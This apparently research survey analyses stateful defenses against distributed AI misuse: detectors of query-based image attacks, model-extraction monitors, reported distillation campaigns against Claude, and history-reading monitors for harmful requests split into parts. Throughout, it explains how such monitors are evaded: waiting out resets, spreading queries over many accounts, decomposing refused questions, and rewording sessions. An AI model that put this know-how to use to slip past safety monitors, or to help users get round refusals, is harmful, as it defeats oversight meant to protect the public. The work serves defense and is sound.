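The fastest attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier needed 1,121 queries and 1,092 reset cycles, so it got barely more than one answer per cycle. With a daily reset, that attack would take three years and the slowest would take 180 years.

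The delay and the storage both grow in proportion to R, so a provider can lengthen the delay by storing more data. For the service with 300 million pictures a day, each extra day between resets requires another 600 gigabytes and adds three years to the fastest attack. Few attackers would wait three years for one altered picture, so a daily reset is quite safe here.

A split request loses much less by waiting. Suppose, generously, that a monitor can link any two parts of an attack while both are in its store. The attacker then sends one part per cycle, and an attack with m parts takes about (m − 1) × R. The table assumes 300 million queries a day, each as cheap to store as a fingerprint:

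| Time between resets | Storage | Fastest image attack | Split request, 3 parts | Split request, 12 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25 GB | 46 days | 2 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 day | 600 GB | 3 years | 2 days | 11 days |
| 1 week | 4.2 TB | 21 years | 2 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 30 days | 18 TB | 90 years | 2 months | 11 months |

In an image attack, the attacker needs each answer before choosing the next query, so any delay is repeated a thousand times or more. Someone splitting a request waits only once for each remaining part, because one answer from a language model can supply a whole part.

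To force someone who splits a request into three parts to spread them over three years, the provider would have to keep every request for about 18 months. At the same traffic, that would take about 330 terabytes of storage. A large company could afford this, but the store would also accumulate 18 months of matched controls.

Even when attackers don't wait between queries, Blacklight becomes less reliable as attacks get shorter. Li, Shan and colleagues removed queries from recordings of five attacks to simulate future attacks that need far fewer. With 50 queries left, Blacklight detected at least 89% of the runs of every attack. With ten left, it detected 91% to 100% of the runs for three attacks, but only 48% for the Boundary Attack and 31% for a version of NES. The remaining queries in those two attacks were often too different from one another for Blacklight to match.

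### How far similarity can go

Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) overturned the assumption that an attacker's useful queries must be similar enough to flag. Their adaptive attacks defeated this family of detectors at rates as high as 99%, according to Li, Zhang and colleagues. Hooda and colleagues, from the same group, also proved that any such detector's detection rate has an upper limit that depends on its false-positive rate.

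In this model, the detector flags a new picture if its embedding lies within a distance τ of a stored one. The false-positive rate f is the chance that two unrelated innocent pictures lie that close together. The encoder that produces the embeddings multiplies every distance by at least K_L and at most K_U. The attacker takes a stored picture and adds random noise δ, drawn from a normal distribution with the same spread β for each color value. M is the average distance between two innocent pictures.

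The proof has two steps. A low false-positive rate requires a small τ. Since innocent pictures are M apart on average, and the encoder stretches distances by at most K_U, the share of innocent pairs farther apart than τ can't exceed K_U × M / τ. That share has to be 1 − f, so τ can be at most K_U × M / (1 − f). A small τ in turn limits what the detector can catch, because it can flag the attacker's picture only if the noise is no longer than τ / K_L. Together these give

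detection rate ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − f) ).

The right-hand side falls when the provider demands fewer false alarms or the attacker uses more noise.

However, the formula is nearly useless for setting a threshold. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% changes 1 / (1 − f) by less than 1%. The limit also stays close to 100% unless the noise is about as long as the distance between unrelated pictures. The attack queries that Li, Shan and colleagues measured were at least 20 times closer together than unrelated pictures are.

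The assumptions don't quite fit Blacklight either. Its rounding gives slightly different pictures the same fingerprint, which the condition on K_L rules out. Also, f refers to a single pair of pictures, while a real detector compares each query with every picture it has stored. If matches were independent, a detector with a million stored pictures would need a false-match rate of about one in a billion per pair to flag only 0.1% of innocent queries.

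The experiments are more informative. Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA, a similar detector that uses a different kind of fingerprint, on a million pictures from each of two collections (for PIHA on ImageNet, they extrapolated from 100,000). With both detectors, catching more attack queries always meant flagging more innocent ones, and noisier queries made the trade-off worse. The extra noise also made it harder for the attacker to tell which change to make next.

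The trade-off can be much harsher for split requests. If two parts of an attack are typically as far apart as two unrelated innocent requests, the detector will link both kinds of pair equally often at any threshold, so its detection rate per pair will equal its false-positive rate per pair. A detector that compares requests two at a time can therefore work only if the parts of an attack are at least somewhat closer together than unrelated requests.

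### Adding up weak links

A detector can use faint similarities by judging many queries together. Li, Zhang and colleagues borrowed this idea from computer security, where specialists trace an intrusion through the chain of events that led to it, called its "provenance". Their detector links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the similarity is too low, and scores each connected group by adding up the similarities of its links.

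The score is a sum because an average would miss careful attackers. Suppose an attacker keeps each query's similarity to its nearest neighbor down to 0.3, while two photographs of the same cat have a similarity of 0.95. A detector that looks at single pairs or averages would flag the cat's owner instead of the attacker. But an attacker who makes each query less similar to the others still has to send many of them. After 200 linked queries, the attacker's group has a score of about 60, while the cat photographs still have a score of 0.95.

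The detector then looks for groups with unusually high scores. It uses Grubbs's test, a standard check for outliers, which calculates

G = (highest score − average score) / standard deviation

and treats the highest score as an outlier if G is above a critical value. The detector sets that group aside and repeats the test until it finds no more. A neural network then examines the shape of each suspicious group. An attack tends to send a burst of variations around one picture, move a step and send another burst, while innocent look-alikes form no regular pattern. The shape matters a great deal: without the neural network, the detector flagged 5.29% of innocent queries in one set of tests, compared with almost none when it was in place.

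In a stream where 1% of the queries belonged to attacks, the full detector caught 96% of the attack queries and flagged 0.04% of the innocent ones. It flagged 0.23% of video frames, while Blacklight flagged 31.68%. The largest improvement came against the adaptive attacks of Feng, Hooda and colleagues, which succeeded in 4% of attempts on average against the full detector, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA.

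In that stream, 98% of the queries the detector flagged were real attacks. With the same error rates, that share would fall to about 19% if only one query in 10,000 were an attack. The researchers trained the neural network on examples of the attack methods they tested, so its performance against an entirely new method is uncertain.

Judging queries in groups delays detection. The neural network examines only groups of more than 15 queries, and the detector needed about 20 queries on average to identify an attack. Two of the adaptive attacks succeeded in 20% and 18% of attempts on CIFAR-10 because they sometimes finished within ten queries.

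Slow detection also helps a patient attacker. The detector empties its store every 24 hours, and Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker who waits for each reset would need 333 days. That figure is the average number of queries in an attack, 6,721, divided by the 20 or so that get through each day. Some attacks are far shorter. One needed only 167 queries on CIFAR-10 and was detected after about 45, so by the same calculation it would take about four days.

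### The order of the answers

Lee and colleagues looked at the classifier's answers as well as the queries. A classifier usually calculates a probability for every label, such as 92% for "truck" and 5% for "car", and the provider has these numbers even if users see only the top label. During an attack, the probability of the original label tends to drift because the attacker uses earlier answers to choose each query. Stills from a security camera may be as similar to one another as an attacker's queries, but the researchers expected the probability to vary without a trend.

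Their detector works in two stages. It begins by collecting similar queries into groups, much as Blacklight does but with coarser rounding, extra randomness and a deliberately low bar for similarity. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector takes the label of the first one and lists the probability that the classifier gave to this label for every query, in order of arrival. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which statisticians use to check whether the values in a series depend on earlier ones:

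Q = n(n + 2) × Σ ρₖ² / (n − k), summed over k from 1 to h.

Here n is the length of the series, ρₖ is the correlation between values k places apart, and h is the largest gap considered. A large Q means the order of the values is unlikely to be random. The detector flags the group if a random order would produce a Q this large less than 2.5% of the time.

The test uses only the order of the queries, not the time between them. A week's pause would not affect the result if the detector still had the earlier queries. But the detector keeps only a limited number of groups and discards those that have been inactive longest, so an attacker can still benefit from waiting.

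Lee and colleagues tested the detector on two classifiers, using 100 series of attack queries and 300 innocent series for each. The innocent series included successive camera stills and noisy copies of a single picture. The detector flagged every attack and none of the innocent series, while Blacklight flagged every attack and about two thirds of the innocent series. Images from a camera filming a slowly changing scene, such as a street at nightfall, might still make the probabilities drift steadily and look like an attack.

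The detector did less well when the researchers hid 50 attack queries among 7,000 innocent ones. It caught nearly all of the attack queries, but its false-positive rate averaged 6% on ImageNet (Blacklight's was 42%) and zero on CIFAR-10. The paper defines this rate in two ways, but its figures fit only one, the share of innocent queries flagged. By that definition, the detector flagged about 420 innocent ImageNet queries along with the roughly 50 from the attack, so only about 11% of the queries it flagged were part of the attack.

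Adaptive attacks of the kind Feng, Hooda and colleagues introduced never succeeded within 50,000 queries, but the researchers ran them only against the stage that groups similar queries. Nobody has shown how well the test of the probabilities works against an attacker who knows about it. That test also needs at least 15 similar queries, about as many as the neural network of Li, Zhang and colleagues needs, so a request split into twelve parts would be complete before either method had enough queries to work with.

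## Detecting attempts to copy a model through many accounts

In model extraction, someone sends a large number of questions to another party's model and trains a copy on the questions and answers. The copier can then get further answers without paying the provider, and can search for adversarial examples offline. As with a split request, each question could come from an ordinary customer, and the harm comes only from the questions taken together. Copiers also spread their questions over many accounts, and one provider of language models has published how many accounts they used and what revealed them.

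### Two detectors for classifiers

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) studied copiers who start with only a few genuine pictures. The copier gets labels for these from the service and uses them to train a rough copy of the model. The copier then uses the copy to help choose altered pictures whose labels would be the most informative, gets labels for those too, and repeats the cycle. Two of the attacks they tested took 1,600 queries against a classifier of handwritten digits and 6,680 against one of traffic signs.

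The researchers' detector, also called PRADA, checks how one client's pictures are spaced:

1. When a client sends a picture, PRADA measures how far it is from the nearest earlier picture that it has kept from the same client and with the same label.
2. It adds this distance to a list.
3. Once the list has more than 100 entries, PRADA drops any that lie over three standard deviations from the average and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
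4. If the fit is too poor, it raises an alarm.

The measure of fit is the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in order of size, x̄ is their average, and the constants aᵢ reflect how values from a bell curve would be spaced. W is close to 1 when the fit is good, and PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a bell curve, and the researchers expected an innocent client's pictures to do much the same. A copier who changes every picture by the same amount produces hundreds of nearly equal distances, which form a spike instead.

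On the digits, PRADA caught two of the three attacks after 120 to 140 queries, at most 40 queries after the copier switched from genuine to altered pictures. The third took 5,560 queries to catch, but it also copied the model slowly. No innocent client set off an alarm. On the traffic signs, PRADA missed one of the four attacks at the lower thresholds, and the threshold that caught all four gave false alarms in 0.1% of the innocent clients' 50-query batches. At that rate, a client who sent 6,000 innocent pictures would have about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. These figures exclude photographs taken from a car approaching a road sign, which set off many more false alarms.

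Juuti and colleagues estimated that a copier who knew the rule would have to send at least three to ten extra queries for every useful one to satisfy it. Later critics pointed out that some copiers satisfy it without trying. PRADA relies on a copier's pictures being artificially spaced, which isn't true of attacks that use ordinary photographs from another collection. *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA insensitive to such attacks, and Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, report that it misses attacks with computer-generated pictures as well.

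Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021), in *SEAT*, took an approach closer to the 2019 detector for adversarial examples, on which Wagner had also worked. SEAT converts each picture into an embedding E(x) and counts the suspiciously similar pairs among one account's queries, that is, the pairs for which

‖E(xᵢ) − E(xⱼ)‖ < δ.

An account that submits too many pairs of near-copies loses its access. The researchers trained the encoder on pictures altered to mislead it, so that it would still recognize disguised near-copies.

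Hooda and colleagues report that the SEAT detector can force an attacker to use as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. They attribute this to the similarity of the queries, since each new picture in a typical attack is a small alteration of an earlier one. However, phone verification for 65 accounts would cost only about $17 at the US price the University of Cambridge reported. Yao and colleagues also list SEAT as unable to detect copying that uses ordinary photographs or several accounts working together.

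Both detectors judge each account separately, and Juuti and colleagues conceded that a copier with enough clients could get past PRADA. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, and PRADA's recall fell from 46% to zero when the copier used 400 clients. Pooling all clients' queries raised recall to 83%. But when 99% of the traffic was innocent, only about 1% of the queries flagged by the pooled version were part of an attack, no better than if it had flagged every query.

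Yao and colleagues' detector compares the classifier's internal response to each query with its responses to typical training pictures. Queries from the same copying method tend to differ from the training pictures in similar ways, whichever account sends them, and the detector identified cooperating accounts with over 91% accuracy. This works because a traffic-sign classifier has a narrow range of normal input, whereas a general-purpose chatbot doesn't. The parts of a split request also needn't come from any repeated method.

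### Campaigns against language models

People usually copy a language model through distillation, which trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic calls covert, industrial-scale copying without permission "illicit distillation".

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). At the US price in the Cambridge study, phone verification for 24,000 accounts would cost about $6,200, a small sum for a company that trains language models.

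The last chapter of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report that also covers hacking and other misuse, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It gives the size of five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak | about 860 at the peak |
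| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | about 6 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not stated | – |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | about 1,100 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the report's figures for two ten-day periods, with almost 300,000 requests for Moonshot and about 3 million exchanges for Zhipu. A limit on each account's volume might have caught Zhipu, but Moonshot's six requests a day per account look like ordinary use. They did come from ordinary users. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as its own model's work and saved at least some of them for training.

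Most of the evidence linking the accounts came from outside the text of the requests. In February, Anthropic cited matching IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, and the metadata led Anthropic to individual researchers. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the coordination harder to notice, but the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans.

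The text of the requests helped with detection when it was repetitive. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which seems harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Alibaba's system added the same prompt to every request, and this linked its accounts, according to Khilar (2026) in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*.

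Anthropic banned accounts, blocked requests, and shared technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also began showing a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training. It can require suspicious accounts to verify their identity.

Bans alone had a limited effect. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Many copiers go through commercial resellers, which replace accounts as they lose them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. In a separate case involving biological research, Anthropic found that the operator of a banned relay returned within days. The company therefore tries to trace the activity to an organization and act against all of its accounts together.

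OpenAI described similar activity in a February 2026 memo to a US House committee. According to passages quoted in The News, OpenAI had seen accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" develop ways to reach its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI had also detected "new, obfuscated methods" for getting around its defenses. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts intended to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning. Google's systems recognized the campaign in real time, but the case study doesn't give the number of accounts or explain what connected the prompts. The providers made these attributions themselves, and Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse.

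### When only the text of the queries is left

Khilar asks what a provider could still detect if network, payment and device data did not link the accounts. The study uses WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and treats each internet address as an account. Khilar placed 50 accounts that were copying the model among the ordinary ones. Each sent about as many queries as a typical user, and together they sent about 1,640 a week.

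The most robust of Khilar's monitors summarizes the topics of each account's queries and calculates how they deviate from the previous four weeks' traffic. If yₐ and y_b are the deviations of two accounts, the monitor compares their directions:

R(a, b) = (yₐ · y_b) / (‖yₐ‖ × ‖y_b‖).

The result is near 1 if both accounts have moved toward the same topics and near 0 if their changes are unrelated. The monitor finds the group of accounts that move together most strongly and scores how concentrated the group's queries are. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than almost any from past weeks.

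Khilar tested this monitor and two related ones on 17 weeks of data not used to design them. When a copying campaign used questions from a mathematics dataset, the monitors caught it in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks without a campaign. In earlier tests, monitors that analyzed accounts one at a time had caught almost nothing. When the copiers' traffic was more like that of ordinary users, the most robust monitor still caught 50% to 57% of campaigns, while the other two caught none. All three also rely on past weeks being free of copying. When past weeks did contain copying, the most robust monitor's recall fell from 98% to 32%.

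These tests made detection easier because copiers made up 14% to 50% of the accounts. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 copiers would be 0.05%. Khilar found no monitor that caught campaigns reliably at an acceptable false-positive rate when the share was 2.5% or less.

Nor do the monitors recognize copying as such. In the earlier tests, innocent groups of three or ten accounts that put a standard mathematics test to the model set off one monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as real copying did. They are matched controls for a whole group of accounts, and Khilar derives a limit from their existence. Suppose that in a fraction π of weeks some innocent group sends queries with exactly the same statistical pattern as the campaign. A test with a false-positive rate of α per week can then catch the campaign in at most

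α / π

of weeks. If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, recall can't exceed 10%.

This could make forwarded requests like Moonshot's impossible to detect from their text, since real users wrote them. But Khilar didn't simulate such a relay, and one that mixes many people's conversations in a single account might still look unusual.

Linking even some of a campaign's accounts makes the rest much easier to find. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of the full set, although the test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and had ideal thresholds.

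### From copying to split requests

Someone copying a model usually has a reason to keep querying it, because more answers improve the copy. Khilar trained a small model on the answers that each copying campaign would have collected and tested it on school mathematics problems. Its score rose by 7.5 percentage points with 1,000 queries, 10.4 with 3,000 and 15.9 with 10,000. Campaigns that escaped every monitor produced at most 42% of the improvement from an easily detected campaign.

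But another small model, which already had most of the skill, gained 9.8 points from 100 queries and nothing more from 900. Someone who splits a request is probably in a similar position, because they have to know how the parts fit together and may lack only a few answers. They can therefore stop after far fewer queries than a sizable copying campaign would make.

Khilar's mathematics shows how much this matters. Suppose ordinary users devote a fraction p of their queries to the topic that the copier needs. Over n queries, the copier can send about

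√(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

more queries on that topic than ordinary users would before even the best test is likely to notice, and this holds even if the provider already knows which accounts to watch. In WildChat, with p = 1.48% and twelve weeks of 1,640 queries, that allows about 51 queries on top of the 291 that ordinary users would send. An extra 51 are of little use to a copier who needs thousands, but a request split into twelve parts needs fewer than a quarter of them. The formula assumes that the copier's questions otherwise look like a random selection of ordinary ones on the topic, so it doesn't rule out a monitor that recognizes a particular combination of parts.

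A split request also leaves less evidence in infrastructure. Thousands of accounts that run for months are likely to share payment cards, network routes or working hours, while three accounts used once each may share nothing that a provider records. An actor who rents accounts from a reseller may be easier to notice, but the provider then identifies the reseller and not its customer. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and Anthropic found one relay account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A monitor that treated all the traffic from such a network as one actor's would combine requests from different people.

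Khilar also proposes an active test: the provider slows down a suspected group of accounts at random times and watches whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged innocent teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time. The test took twelve weeks, and someone with only two questions left to ask would not shift enough traffic to measure.

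We can't calculate recall from the providers' disclosures, because nobody knows how many campaigns the providers missed. Anthropic named three companies in February and seven in September, which could mean more copying, better detection or both. The campaigns they found were also very large. The smallest with a published size, which Google disclosed, used about 100,000 prompts, over 8,000 times as many as a request split into twelve parts.

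## Monitors that read one user's whole history

A task split into twelve requests gives too little data for the statistical tests that reveal model copying, but a language model can easily read all twelve together. A provider can therefore have a model read a user's past requests and judge whether they add up to a forbidden task. In their 2025 study, revised in 2026, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested this idea for users who keep to one account.

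### Measuring what an attacker gains

Testing such a monitor requires tasks on which splitting really helps. The researchers measured that help as misuse uplift, which is the attacker's success with a strong, guarded model minus the success of a weak, unguarded model alone:

uplift = accuracy(weak + strong) − accuracy(weak).

An attacker benefits from splitting a question for the strong model only if the weak model can't answer it and the strong model refuses to answer it when asked directly. The second condition ruled out WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, because leading models almost never refuse its questions.

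The researchers instead had GPT-4.1 write 7,500 new biology questions in three rounds, starting from the WMDP ones. They kept a question only if it had a correct answer, safety-trained models consistently refused it, and a weak model did no better than guessing. Of the 57 questions that passed, they dropped seven that were too similar to others. They named the collection Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses and share the remaining 50 questions only with researchers who apply for access.

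When the attacker put these questions to GPT-5 directly, only 1.3% of its answers were correct, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, presumably because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. When the attacker split each question and combined the answers, accuracy rose to 50.6%. The weak model got 28% to 33% right when it answered the parts itself, so GPT-5 added roughly 20 percentage points, much less than the 49-point gap between the two GPT-5 figures. With only 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points.

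Splitting doesn't generally improve a model's answers. It lowered accuracy on WMDP questions, which GPT-4.1 answers directly. The uplift shrinks as the attacker's own model improves. Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download, scored 73% alone and 73% with help from GPT-5, though help from Gemini 2.5 raised its score to 85%.

A better guarded model can increase the uplift. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, compare a deployed model with an ideal one that has learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. Let R be the chance that k answers from the deployed model combine into something forbidden, and R* the same chance for the ideal model. If Δ is the deployed model's average excess loss per answer, a measure of how far its predictions fall short of the ideal, then

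|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ / 2).

Larger models usually have a smaller excess loss, so their risk has to lie closer to R*. If the training data already contains the scattered pieces of a forbidden answer, R* is high and a better model will tend to supply them. However, the formula is too loose to give a useful number. With five answers of 200 words each and an excess loss of 0.01 per word, it limits the difference between the two probabilities to about 2.2, but probabilities can't differ by more than 1 anyway. The experiments are better evidence. Across 600 harmful goals, larger Qwen and Gemma models could give an attacker more useful material than smaller ones from the same families.

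### Recognizing a single part

Before testing monitors with a memory, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues checked how well Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small safety classifier, could recognize one part of a split request without seeing the others. They mixed parts of the refused questions with parts of WMDP questions, which served as the innocent prompts.

They report the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means some threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

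The AUC was 0.60 for parts of split requests and 0.71 for jailbreaks. Training the classifier on a fifth of the prompts raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. The test was generous because the same model had written all the attacks, so the classifier may have learned patterns in that model's writing. Even so, the trained classifier rated about one innocent prompt in four as more harmful than a typical part of an attack.

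A high AUC can also come from a flaw in the test data. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes an extreme case in CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 conversations. Every harmful conversation has three user messages and every innocent one has only one, so counting messages gives a perfect AUC of 1. The WMDP comparison avoids a flaw this obvious because both groups consist of parts of exam-style questions on hazardous subjects.

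### A window and a buffer

The simplest monitor with a memory reads a rolling window of the user's latest prompts. Its model can read only a limited amount of text, which Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues assumed to be about 30 prompts. The monitor worked well when about half of a user's prompts belonged to an attack. It failed when innocent prompts heavily outnumbered harmful ones, because each new prompt pushes the oldest out of the window.

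A monitor must see at least two parts of a split request to notice any connection. If one prompt in ten belongs to the attack and the order is random, a window of 30 prompts contains two or more parts about 82% of the time. If one in a hundred does, that falls to about 4%. A customer who sends many unrelated prompts while splitting a request would dilute the window this way without trying.

The researchers' second design keeps the most suspicious prompts instead of the latest:

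1. The trained classifier scores each prompt by itself.
2. The monitor keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring prompts, however old they are.
3. A language model reads these prompts in order, from most to least suspicious, and judges whether the user is harmful.
4. If it judges the user harmful, the provider refuses that user's later requests.

Innocent prompts dilute this buffer less because a new prompt displaces a harmful one only if it looks more suspicious. A cooking question almost never would, so the buffer can keep one part of a split request from hundreds of prompts ago.

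However, this protection depends on how accurate the scores are. An AUC of 0.76 means that, on average, 24% of innocent prompts outrank a randomly chosen part. In a history of 400 prompts on equally sensitive subjects, an average of about 96 innocent prompts would rank above each part, and there are only 30 places. Many parts would be left out, but a few may be enough for the monitor to recognize the task.

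The buffer helped the larger model more than the smaller one. The small trained classifier's AUC rose from 0.76 on single prompts to 0.79 on users. Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, was worse at judging single prompts but much better at finding what 30 prompts had in common, and its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

A monitor with an AUC of 0.86 would be less useful in practice than it sounds. If the scores of attackers and innocent users both follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of attackers means flagging about 40% of innocent users. Under the same assumption, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% would catch only about 21% of attackers. On the invented service with a million users and 100 attackers, it would flag 21 attackers and 9,999 innocent users.

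Dilution still raised false positives significantly for every classifier that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tried, with the buffer as well as without it. They also measured precision at much heavier dilution, with the threshold set to catch 90% of attacks:

| Harmful share of an attacker's prompts | Precision, single prompts | Precision, buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
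| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

The researchers conclude that the buffer dramatically outperforms the check on single prompts, but the two columns count different things. The first seems to count prompts, so its precision has to fall as harmful prompts become rarer. The second counts users, and an attacker who sends more innocent prompts is still one attacker. (The paper also lists a false-positive rate for each entry, but it always equals 100% minus the precision, so it is really the share of flags that are wrong.)

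The result in the last row is suspiciously good. The main experiment used histories of 10 to 400 prompts. At a rate of one harmful prompt in 4,000, even the longest history would usually contain none, and a monitor could catch 90% of such attackers only by flagging almost everyone. Unless the researchers used much longer histories for this test, the 17.4% probably reflects the share of attackers among the test users more than how well the buffer works. In every row, more than four in five flags were wrong.

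### When the whole record fits

Recent models can read far more than 30 prompts, so a provider might give them a user's whole history. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested whether that makes a buffer unnecessary, using 26 attacks and 28 innocent cases, most of them spread over 20 to 40 sessions. Many of the attacks try to make a company's agent leak data or exceed its authority, so they are similar to split requests rather than clear examples of them.

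Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every case three ways: one session at a time, from the full log in a single reading, and from a buffer of the 50 highest-ranked messages. Of the 26 original attacks, it caught 25 from the buffer and 23 from the full log. It caught all 26 when judging one session at a time, because each attack contained at least one session that looked wrong by itself.

Azarafrooz then had another model reword the suspicious sessions to make them look like authorized work. In 12 of the attacks, no single session looked suspicious any more. The published lists of hits and misses show how each method did on both groups:

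| Method | Caught, some session still suspicious (14 attacks) | Caught, no session suspicious (12 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 14 | 0 |
| Full log | 8 | 5 |
| Buffer of 50 messages | 13 | 6 |

When the model read a user's full log, it missed six attacks that contained a session it had flagged when reading that session alone. The logs were short enough to fit, since nearly all were under about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), a tenth of what the model can take in. The model seems to have given little weight to the few odd sessions among dozens that looked routine.

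The buffer was much better than the full log at keeping track of such sessions, but hardly better when no session looked suspicious, as happens when a request is split well. It also raised fewer false alarms. Of 14 innocent cases designed to resemble attacks, the buffer flagged three, the full log seven and the single-session check nine.

These numbers are small. Of all 26 reworded attacks, the model caught seven only with the buffer and one only with the full log. A split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time by chance. The model also received different instructions with the buffer, which may account for some of the difference. Azarafrooz works for Intrinsec AI.

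Isak and Dressman compared a similar buffer with their own monitor, which keeps a permanent record of the components each user has obtained. They used 336 test cases, with real chatbot conversations and failed attacks as the negative examples. Judging each session alone gave 96.2% precision but only 44.6% recall. A buffer of the 20 messages closest to a list of dangerous components raised recall to 72.0%, with 94.5% precision. The permanent record raised recall to 75.0%. If half of the cases were attacks, the record caught about five more than the buffer, a small gain for keeping a permanent record on every user.

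Isak and Dressman argue in their introduction that innocent sessions weaken a buffer, but in their results, adding them made little difference to any of the three methods. This conflicts less than it seems with the findings of Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, because ordinary chatbot conversations rarely resemble a list of dangerous components and so don't take up places in the buffer. Parts of WMDP questions do resemble such a list, so they can take up those places.

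A buffer also relies on its entries being different. When Isak and Dressman made the entries similar, the buffer's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while recall for the record of components fell only from 73% to 66%. A buffer that merged near-copies would probably avoid most of its loss.

### Monitors that follow one conversation

Other monitors avoid long histories by following a single conversation. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed lightweight sequential monitors, which judge split requests cumulatively as they arrive. Liao and colleagues describe this approach as effective when the entire history is visible in one conversation.

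Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, concentrate on when a monitor should step in. Blocking at the first mention of a sensitive subject would stop many innocent conversations, while blocking after the user has everything is useless. Their monitor, TurnGate, therefore looks for the first answer that would give the user enough to do harm. If xₜ is the conversation up to turn t, including the answer that the model is about to give, and g is the harmful goal, the right turn is

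t* = the smallest t for which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1,

where Suff is 1 if the conversation contains enough to achieve g and 0 if it doesn't. For an innocent conversation, t* is infinite and the monitor should never block.

TurnGate checks the planned answer before the user sees it. The same question may get a vague reply or a complete set of instructions, and only the instructions give the user the missing piece. A check that covers only requests has to predict which reply the model will give.

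To train the monitor, the researchers simulated 16,000 conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated attacker explored different paths toward a harmful goal, and another model marked the turn at which each conversation first contained enough information to achieve that goal. The researchers paired the harmful conversations with innocent ones that used the same technical vocabulary. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The training rewarded it for letting harmless turns pass and for blocking at the marked turn, and penalized it for missing that turn, blocking too early or blocking an innocent user.

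Shen and colleagues compared TurnGate with several other monitors, including a sequential one that relied on instructions instead of special training:

| Monitor | Harmful conversations missed | Blocked too early | Blocked at the right turn | Innocent conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Sequential monitor, Qwen3-4B | 83% | 9% | 8% | 10% |
| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | 41% | 30% | 29% | 35% |
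| TurnGate, Qwen3-4B | 18% | 41% | 41% | 17% |

An early block still stops the attack, so it counts as a catch. By that measure, TurnGate caught 82% of harmful conversations, but it found the right turn in only half of those. Pramod and colleagues had the same difficulty with agents.

Shen and colleagues describe the number of innocent conversations blocked as low. The rate was 17%, which would be high for a live service, but these conversations were matched controls on sensitive subjects, which most users seldom discuss. People who discuss them for work would be blocked more often. If errors were independent, a user with ten such conversations would have about an 84% chance of being blocked at least once.

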